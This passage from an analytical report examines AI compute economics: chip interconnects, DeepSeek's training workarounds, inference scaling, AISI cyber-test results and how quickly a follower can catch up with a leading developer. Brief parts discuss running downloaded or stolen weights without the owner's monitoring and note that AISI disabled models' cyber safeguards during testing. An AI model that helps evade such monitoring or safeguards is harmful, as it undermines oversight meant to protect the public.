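A bigger domain isn't always better, because how the chips are connected also matters. Google arranges its TPUs, the chips it designs for AI, in a three-dimensional grid where each chip connects directly only to its neighbours. Data for a distant chip has to pass through others, which is a drawback when a model's router can send data to experts on any chip. Nvidia and Huawei instead use switches that connect any chip in the domain to any other.

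CloudMatrix384 makes up for weaker chips with more of them. It fills 16 racks, four of which contain only switches, and a chip loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it sends data to another server in the system, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each chip package contains two processors, so the system has enough to give every expert in DeepSeek-R1 its own. Relative to its chips' peak speed, the system generated more text than H100s and H800s did in published results. Those results came from older eight-chip servers, so the comparison doesn't show how the system would do against a GB300 rack.

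Outside estimates of how many of these systems have shipped are rough because chip companies don't disclose sales consistently. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. In January 2026 it estimated that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had together delivered the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). One TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100s, so a full pod equals about 21,000 H100s.

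Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, double its 2025 output, according to a report that TrendForce cites. The CloudMatrix paper's efficiency figures imply that each 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If Huawei met the plan, its 910Cs for the year would equal about 450,000 H100s, or 3% of the world's stock at the start of that year. Huawei also makes newer chips, and it planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend units of all kinds.

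### What a rival can't download

The CloudMatrix paper describes the system down to the number of switch chips on each board, but building one still requires a factory that can make the processors and another that can package them with *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Huawei has struggled with both. When it introduced CloudMatrix, its processors came mainly from TSMC in Taiwan and its memory from Korea, according to SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory was the bottleneck by September 2025. TrendForce cites a 2026 analysis that still names production capacity as the main limit.

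These shortages can limit how widely a developer serves a model it has already built. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it warned that it couldn't serve the model at full volume until Huawei's new Ascend 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*).

Experience with custom chips takes years to build. Google has run its services on its own chips for more than a decade, and Ironwood is the seventh generation. A company that started designing a chip today would probably need several years to get a first version into data centres, and by then the leaders would have newer chips.

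Speed also depends on software, especially *kernels*, small programs that each run one operation on one kind of chip. A good kernel can make the same hardware several times faster. K3's experts worked differently enough from earlier models' that no existing kernel could run them. LMSYS started at 44 tokens a second for a single user and reached 113 after 15 rounds of changes, some of which used code from Nvidia's engineers. The largest gains came from merging communication with other steps. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, recorded a hundredfold improvement on DeepSeek V4 within 26 days, presumably because the software barely worked at first.

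Moonshot released several kernels for K3, but its attention kernels run only on Nvidia chips from the H100 generation or later, and it did not release the ones needed for training or for generating text word by word. A follower with different chips can use the idea but has to rewrite the code.

Some models also suit one machine better than another. K3's predecessor sent each token to eight experts as 7,168 numbers. K3 sends each token to twice as many experts but uses half as many numbers, so the traffic per layer stays the same. Chen and colleagues suspect that Moonshot chose the sizes for this reason. They also note that several recent open-weight models have widened their experts to 3,072, which gives chips more arithmetic to do for each byte they receive. A follower whose machines have a different balance between computing speed and link speed might do better with other sizes, but would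 have to run experiments to find them.

### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the links inside each server from 900 to 400 GB a second, counting both directions. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek designed the model and its training around the slower links.

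For training, DeepSeek assigned different layers and different experts to different chips. It ruled out *tensor parallelism*, which splits each matrix multiplication across several chips that then have to exchange partial results at every layer.

Next it divided the 256 experts in each layer into eight groups of 32, put each group on its own server, and restricted the router to sending each token to at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. Without the restriction, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, so the restriction halves the worst-case traffic on the slow network.

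DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the outgoing data. The results came back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so total traffic fell by a quarter. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips compute on one batch while another batch's data was in transit.

The workarounds had drawbacks. During training, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek also developed a more compact number format that kept accuracy high, but dropped it because converting to and from it could add 50–100% to the communication work. DeepSeek had to test its methods on smaller models first. For example, it tested training in 8-bit arithmetic on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, where accuracy fell by less than 0.25%.

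Even so, V3's pretraining used its chips almost as fully as a well-run job normally does, so DeepSeek lost rather little compute to the slow links, though working around them took a lot of engineering. The network it designed could have connected 16,384 chips for about $4,400 each, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. DeepSeek connected just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

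Other developers don't have to repeat all this work. DeepSeek published its 8-bit arithmetic code, DualPipe, and DeepEP, a library for sending tokens to experts. Moonshot published MoonEP, a library that balances the load across chips. The other chips normally have to wait for the one with the most popular experts, so MoonEP copies busy experts onto idle chips and gives every chip the same number of tokens at every step. It copies them over Nvidia's fast links, so it would help less on a cluster without those links.

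Some of these methods also work on more than one maker's chips. According to zerofuturetech's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek tested V4's method for running experts on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and it sped up the model by 1.5 to 1.7 times on each.

V3 is a quarter the size of K3, and DeepSeek trained it before long agent tasks became a large part of reinforcement learning. Its success shows that clever design can make up for slow links at that size, but the same tricks may not be enough for a model of 20 trillion parameters.

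### Training with little communication

A more radical way to cope with slow links is to use them less often. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different text and combine their corrections after every step. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing how that copy has changed.

In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of this to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents. The groups of chips exchanged updates only every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Together, these changes cut the traffic 400-fold. In 2026 the Covenant project trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the training took 4.8×10²³ FLOP, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's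 pretraining compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated total.

These methods help a developer whose chips are in several places. They don't reduce the arithmetic, and each group still has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. A mixture-of-experts model exchanges data inside each copy at every layer, and DiLoCo doesn't reduce that traffic, which is what slows such models down. Ten sites could use DiLoCo to train a model together if each had a GB300 rack and the model fit in one rack, but they couldn't use it to train K3 with only one H100 server each.

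Reinforcement learning can be easier to spread out, because separate servers can generate attempts without exchanging data. They need regular updates to the model, but with LoRA these can be small. In LMSYS's run, each update transferred only the added parameters, not the 1.56 TB of original ones.

### Buying or renting a rival's chips

A developer can avoid designing a chip if a competitor will sell it one. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that rival companies trained and served Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google has begun to sell TPUs as well as rent them out. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind does by 2029.

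TPUs can also be cheaper than Nvidia's chips for some work. In one benchmark at 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.18 on Ironwood, compared with $0.22 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 on its B300 (SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood*). The software for custom chips is also becoming more open. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis judged that Trainium was now good for training models, though it had been better known for running them. It also noted that Trainium works directly with PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use.

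Custom chips give a rich American laboratory little advantage over its peers, because they too can get the hardware, the compiler and help from some of the maker's engineers in one contract. That contract may be enormous. Anthropic's TPU purchase, for example, was for more than a gigawatt of capacity. A small developer can rent the same chips, but not enough of them for a frontier training run.

Chinese developers have fewer sellers to choose from because American export controls cover the best chips and, since November 2026, many rentals abroad. Huawei has tried to make it easier to switch to its chips. According to Wccftech, Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies planned to use the Ascend 950PR more widely than its predecessors, partly because it works better with programs written for Nvidia's software. The 950PR is mainly for running models, and its speed is between the H100's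 and the H200's. Huawei's version for training, the 950DT, was not due until the end of 2026.

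## Advances that need compute every time they are used

A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Some advances add little to training costs but a lot to inference costs. For example, o1's users would have to pay for a hundred times as much thinking on every problem to get the higher AIME scores in Ord's comparison with reinforcement learning.

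### How extra compute improves an answer

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. An agent can work this way for hours. When the record of its work gets too long for the model to read at once, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary so the agent can continue.

A developer can also run many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten at $20 an attempt costs $200 per solution. This requires some way to recognise the right answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the effect of such feedback in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions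 written by experts, repeated submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each submission was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the 9.3-point gain is an overestimate because, as with pass@k, they counted a question as solved if any submission was correct.

Teams of agents combine both methods. A coordinator splits up a job, other copies of the model work on the parts at the same time, and the coordinator puts the results together. Noam Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* includes such teams among the methods that keep improving performance as developers spend more on inference. Twenty agents may finish sooner than one, but they use about twenty times as many tokens an hour, plus the tokens needed to read each other's messages.

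Extra inference compute can partly make up for a weaker model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that it can improve reasoning more than using a larger model does.

### What a larger budget buys

The clearest published curve comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which tested models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI measured each task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, then found the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models, that length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

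Token prices turn this into spending per task. SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 as $15 per million tokens written, $3 per million tokens read, and $0.30 per million if the server has already processed and stored the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that coding agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, and that 80% of the reading is at the stored-text price. On that mix, a million tokens cost about $1.38. The smaller budget would then cost $3.50 a task and the larger one $69. (AISI tested other models, so the dollar figures are only a guide.)

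Twenty times the spending therefore made tasks seven times as long feasible. If task length follows a straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes, each tenfold increase in spending makes the feasible task about 4.5 times as long.

In AISI's tests, the length of tasks another recent model could handle rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of token budgets. With the large budget, it could handle longer tasks than the best models could with the small one. A follower with a somewhat weaker model can therefore match what the leader's model does with the small budget, but it uses about twenty times as many tokens, and the leader can raise its own budget too.

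Some tasks require a minimum amount of compute. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, would take a skilled person about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which would cost about $42 at K3's prices. AISI estimates that agents need millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. At the same prices, a billion tokens would cost about $1,400.

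Extra compute barely helps on some tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million, and scores rose by only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, though they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. AISI suspects that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The two oldest models also stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than the newer ones, so a follower with an old model can't always raise its score by adding compute.

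Better software around a model sometimes improves results more than a bigger budget does. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an agent has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard software at its maximum effort setting. With software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% for $19,000 at a lower effort setting. A follower can copy that kind of improvement at almost no cost.

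### When one good answer is enough

Some results are valuable even if a model produces them only once. A mathematical proof doesn't improve if a thousand agents find it, and a faster training algorithm keeps saving compute after the agent that found it has stopped running.

In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network test, in every completed run without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

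| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't buy this result for $168. The result still shows how little inference a very hard task can take. Even if a follower needed a hundred runs for one success, it would spend less than $17,000.

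The obstacle is access to a good enough model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and nothing in AISI's results suggests that spending a few hundred dollars more would have helped. But once a developer has trained a model that can do the task, a follower that can query it needs no chips of its own.

### When the value comes from volume

A company that wants to answer a billion people, or run many agents day and night, needs compute for every answer and every hour the agents run. At K3's prices, an agent that writes 35 tokens a second without a pause costs about $4.50 an hour, or $109 a day. A thousand of them cost $40 million a year, more than seven times what DeepSeek spent on pretraining V3.

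At larger volumes the number of chips becomes the limit. The number of agents that can run at once is

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip × 3,600 / tokens per agent-hour

Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. One GB200 rack of 72 chips could generate about 400,000 tokens a second for short requests. The rates below are Epoch AI's worldwide totals divided by the 3.4 million such chips sold by the end of 2025. At 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users will accept, an agent-hour takes 126,000 tokens.

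| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second per chip | Agents on 10,000 chips | Agents on 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 1.7 million | 170 million |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| 128,000 | 150 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |

Agents that work with long texts need far more hardware, because a chip has to process all the text and then reread its stored record of that text for every new token. An agent that can reuse this record between requests needs less hardware than the table implies, because Epoch AI assumed no reuse.

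Even so, these are probably best-case figures. At the middle rate, a chip would generate 6.4 million tokens an hour. At Moonshot's price for K2.6 of $4 per million output tokens, that would bring in about $25 an hour, not counting charges for input tokens. This is several times what such a chip usually rents for, yet Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells K2.6 at close to cost. Either Moonshot uses much worse chips or real servers run well below these rates.

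With 10,000 modern chips, a follower could run thousands of agents, and probably tens of thousands. A leader with a million chips could run a hundred times as many of the same agents, however many each chip can run. If the agents do AI research, their experiments also use chips from the same stock.

The number of chips needed to serve a model depends as much on how people use it as on how many people use it. Suppose a billion users each get ten 1,000-token answers a day. At the short-request rate, and with demand spread evenly over the day, about 20,000 chips could serve them. Suppose instead that the same billion people use agents as heavily as Meta's employees, who each use about a million written tokens a day by Epoch AI's estimate. Serving them would take 6.6 million chips at the middle rate, nearly twice the 3.4 million in Epoch AI's count.

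A model that needs less compute per task has the same effect as extra chips. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same overall score, but the tests cost $3.26 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Claude. Prices include profit margins, so the gap in compute may be smaller or larger than the gap in price. If the two gaps were the same, GPT-6 Astra would do as much work on 10,000 chips as Claude would on about 23,000.

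### What possession of the weights gives

A follower that downloads or steals a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run by copying a file, but it still needs chips to run the model. It can also fine-tune the model, distil it using its full output probabilities, and run it without the owner's usage limits or monitoring.

Kimi K3 is a good example because anyone can download it. Running it for a year on Hyperstack's setup of 32 H100s would cost about $560,000, at $64 an hour. That is a tenth of what DeepSeek paid to pretrain V3, and many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford it.

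One such setup is enough to work through hard problems a few at a time, but running many agents at once takes far more chips. K3 uses 3.25 times as many parameters per token as K2.6, so as a rough guess each chip can run 3.25 times fewer agents. A 72-chip rack could then run about 1,100 K3 agents that read 25,000 tokens per request, or about 90 that read 128,000. (K3's attention design saves memory on long texts, so the second figure may be too low.) By the same guess, a million agents that read 128,000 tokens per request would need about 780,000 chips, and having the weights doesn't reduce that number.

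Two groups with the same model weights can therefore have quite different abilities. On AISI's curve, a group that can run 2.5 million tokens per task can use the model for 2-hour tasks, while a group that can run 50 million can use it for 14-hour tasks. Even a thief with little money can pay for the larger budget on a few valuable tasks. Theft is therefore most worrying where a single success does a lot of harm, and least useful to a company that wants to win the leader's customers.

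Copied weights also go out of date. On AISI's cyber tests in 2026, open-weight models matched closed ones that had come out four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models would also match the more recent jumps in closed models.

### When demand outgrows supply

The cost of running a model depends on how much others are using their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand appears to grow about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens processed by Google and by the industry as a whole. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about 2.9-fold each year.

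The starting levels of supply and demand are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 could write 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request includes. To estimate demand, it assumed that every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, which gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. At the top of that demand range, coding agents with 128,000-token requests would already need eight times the available capacity. With 25,000-token requests, demand would catch up with supply in about five months. At the bottom of the demand range, it would take more than three years.

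Epoch AI thinks a chip shortage is likely near, particularly for agents that work with long texts. This is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use today are, and a smaller model that does the same job frees up chips. There were signs of a shortage by spring 2026. Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. The newsletter FutureParty reported that rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, had nearly doubled.

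A compute shortage hurts some followers more than others. If prices double, a $168 task costs another $168, which hardly matters to a laboratory that needs a few good answers, but running a thousand K3 agents costs another $40 million a year. A follower that rents its chips pays the increase immediately, while a company that owns them, or signed a long contract before prices rose, doesn't. New chips are also hard to get when the largest cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

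Rationing may matter more than price. Epoch AI expects sellers to reserve their largest models for customers whose work justifies the cost and to move everyday users to smaller ones. A follower that relies on a leader's model for coding, distillation or research could have its quota cut just when it needs more. Everyday users may lose less, because small models improve quickly and Epoch AI expects them to match today's best models soon.

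A follower that trains its own model has to divide its chips between serving customers and doing research. The more popular its product, the fewer chips it has left to build the next one. It can shift some of this load by releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, so that cloud companies and users run the model on their own hardware. The follower then doesn't pay to run the model for them, but it gives up much of the revenue that would have paid for more chips.

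## How a compute gap limits the speed at which ideas spread

A follower that knows a training recipe but lacks the compute to use it can wait. Chips get cheaper, the follower buys more of them, and better algorithms get more out of each one, until the follower has enough effective compute for the training run. How long this takes depends on the size of the gap and how fast the follower's effective compute grows.

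### The lag formula

Suppose a leader releases a model and publishes the complete recipe on the same day. Let G be the compute used in the leader's run divided by the compute of the largest run the follower could start that day. Let g be the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. After t years the follower can start a run g^t times as large, so it has to wait until g^t equals G. If the run itself takes T years,

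lag = ln(G) / ln(g) + T

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute it needs to copy an advance. If the computing it gets from its chips quadruples each year and better algorithms triple what it gets out of each operation, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and it closes the gap in ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold and the wait to about 6 months. Adding a three-month training run brings the total to about 14 months without distillation and 9 months with it.

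These inputs are illustrative. The fourfold growth is slightly below the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports. The threefold growth is rounded up from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8, which covers only pretraining. The factor of three for distillation is one interpretation of Epoch AI's "several times".

Not every follower can quadruple its computing power each year, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. A follower with a fixed budget can add computing power only through better chips, which deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year.

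| Yearly growth in the follower's chips | Wait with a tenfold gap | Wait if distillation closes a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 2.5-fold (in line with chip sales) | 14 months | 7 months |
| 1.5-fold (fixed budget, better chips) | 18 months | 10 months |
| None | 25 months | 13 months |

If a follower's chip supply stops growing while the leader's computing keeps quadrupling each year, the gap in the last row will grow to 40-fold for next year's model and 160-fold for the one after that. Without distillation, the wait will rise from 25 months to 40 and then 55. Huawei's customers face a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI hardware to improve substantially by 2030, even as export controls constrain its most important ways of scaling up.

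The time needed to cover a compute gap rises with the logarithm of the gap, so a much larger gap adds relatively little delay. With twelvefold annual growth, a hundredfold gap takes 22 months to cover, only twice as long as a tenfold one. A follower could therefore gain more by sustaining its growth rate than by closing part of the gap once.

A follower could also start sooner and train for longer. If a run can't use improvements that arrive after it starts, the best plan with twelvefold growth is to start after about 9 months and train for 5, which saves only two weeks. A follower with no new chips should start after 11 months and train for 11, which saves about six months.

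### Why the leader stays ahead while abilities spread

If a leader and a follower both increase their effective compute twelvefold a year, and the follower has a tenth as much as the leader, the follower can start any given training run 11 months after the leader could. The follower keeps reaching new abilities, but the leader continues to advance too.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that any given budget, including the leader's, buys higher performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew the same distinction for methods that need less data.

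The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, an example of the access effect. But a company that spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better classifier, if the task left room for improvement.

A lead in compute often doesn't give a lasting lead in performance, because some tasks have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute has almost nothing left to gain on that task. Near such a ceiling, more efficient use of compute barely improves the leader's results (the performance effect), but it still lets developers with less compute reach the same level (the access effect), so they catch up. The leader may still keep its customers, for instance because it has built the model into products they already use.

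In direct competition, a small advantage can be worth a lot. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, leaving very little for a follower that has nearly caught up.

The order in which developers reach an ability also matters for safety. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders and then to spread. The lag gives governments and companies time to prepare defences. A leader can use its better model to find and fix software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them, but this may not work in biology, where attacking can be much easier than defending.

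### How fast the price of an ability falls

Access spreads even faster to people who only want to use a model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

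The full analysis, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. They fell fastest when an ability was new, with the annual rate slowing from 75-fold at first to 4.7-fold two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium.

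At the average rate of price decline, a customer who can pay only a tenth of the original price waits about 11 months. This happens to match the wait in the lag formula, but the two measure different things. Prices include profit margins, and companies may sell some models at a loss to win customers. A cheap answer can also come from a small model distilled from a much more expensive one, so a falling price doesn't show that a new competitor could train such a model as cheaply.

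*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the fall, at 5- to 10-fold a year for the best models. After using open models to account for competition and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, which is close to the figure in the lag formula.

### Whether the gap eventually closes

A constant lag assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even a leader that keeps spending exponentially more should end up with little advantage over a follower whose budget never grows, because each further increase in compute improves a model less.

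In their model, two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. With the Chinchilla scaling law, the difference between their losses after t years is

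A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the starting compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. The unavoidable part of the loss is the same for both, so it cancels out.

| Years after the start | Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 100 billion times | 0.01 |

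At first the leader improves faster, so its advantage grows. After a little over three years, it has so little room left to improve that the follower starts to catch up. A difference of 0.20 means the follower's model gives the right token a probability about 18% lower on average than the leader's does, and a difference of 0.01 means about 1% lower.

The timing depends on the scaling law. With the flatter law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the turning point comes after about ten years. The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range had moved closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. For models of a fixed size, the gap looked constant or growing, though the data were sparse.

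Gundlach and colleagues also point out a weakness in using loss. Learning arithmetic makes a model much more useful but hardly changes its average loss, because only a small share of text requires arithmetic to predict. Their argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount for them to learn. Models can learn things beyond that text through reinforcement learning and from text generated by models, and the researchers are unsure whether their conclusion still holds in those cases.

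### Measures with and without a ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, revises the claim and argues that whether a follower catches up depends on how one measures ability. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't.

If a measure has a maximum, the performance gap between two developers always closes. On a test scored from 0 to 100%, both approach the same highest achievable score as their compute grows. The leader gets close to it sooner, but its score can then barely rise while the other developer catches up.

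The gap between developers is harder to judge on measures without a maximum. Suppose both developers start with one unit of compute, and the follower's grows tenfold a year while the leader's grows a hundredfold. After five years, the follower's compute is a 1 followed by 5 zeros and the leader's is a 1 followed by 10. The leader's number always has twice as many zeros, including after fifty years, when the counts are 50 and 100.

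If a measure adds one point for each extra zero, the leader is 5 points ahead after five years and 50 points ahead after fifty. If it adds one point only when the number of zeros doubles, the leader is always one point ahead. The follower can close the gap only if the measure grows even more slowly. Mathematicians write this borderline rate as log log C because counting zeros is one logarithm and counting how often that number doubles is another.

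It is extraordinarily slow. Raising compute from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP would add a single point.

For the exact statement, let P(C) be the score a model reaches with compute C, and assume that P is differentiable and never falls as compute rises. The measure is meek if, for all yearly growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting compute C₀,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

The theorem says that P is always meek if it has an upper bound. If it has none, and its slope with respect to log log C eventually only rises or only falls, it is meek exactly when

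P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The borderline case shows where the condition comes from. If P(C) = log log C, the leader's advantage is

log[(t × log b + log C₀) / (t × log a + log C₀)]

As t grows, log C₀ becomes negligible and the advantage approaches log(log b / log a), which is above zero. If compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, the classification stays the same but the gap takes longer to close.

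### Success rates and task lengths

Whether a better model is worth paying for can depend on how users measure its performance. Suppose a software engineer checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Once a cheap model gets nearly everything right, she has little reason to pay for a better one. A second engineer wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish, so a better model always helps him.

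A small gain in per-step reliability lets an agent finish much longer jobs, because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and any error ruins the job, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 690 steps. At 99.99%, it has the same chance of finishing a job of about 6,900 steps.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can finish half the time. In METR's data this length doubled about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a follower that matches the leader when GPT-4 comes out in March 2023 and then moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed, because its spending doesn't grow. Their assumptions give these figures:

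| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower | Task length at 50% success, leader | Task length at 50% success, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

After ten years the follower is almost as good at one-hour tasks, but the leader's model can finish jobs about 200 times as long. (This is an illustration and not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold for tasks that take a person seven years.)

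Which column matters depends on the purpose. A cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, so a bigger computer doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, though engines that play each other can keep getting stronger. For a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, most of the harm may come once a model is good enough, and a follower will eventually reach that level. But more compute can keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can hit at once.

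If contracts go to whichever developer has the best model, the leader can win every one, however small its advantage. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover such cases, because the reward depends on several developers' models at once.

Export controls that limit a rival's chips can create a lasting gap in abilities that have no ceiling, but they only delay the rival in abilities that do, as long as its effective compute keeps growing. That delay could still be long enough to matter, because the gap on a measure with a ceiling usually widens before it closes.

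### When leaders stop sharing

These models assume that the follower benefits from the same improvements in algorithms and hardware as the leader. Pilz and colleagues doubted this in 2023. OpenAI had published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4. The researchers thought that new methods by then spread mainly when employees changed companies. Companies that design their own chips also get them earlier and more cheaply than outsiders.

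Mertens and colleagues found that, below the frontier, developers' private techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to efficiency gains. If half of the threefold yearly gain in algorithms (on a logarithmic scale) stayed private, the follower would gain only 1.7-fold each year. A tenfold gap would then delay it by 14 months instead of 11, and the gap in effective compute would widen 1.7-fold every year.

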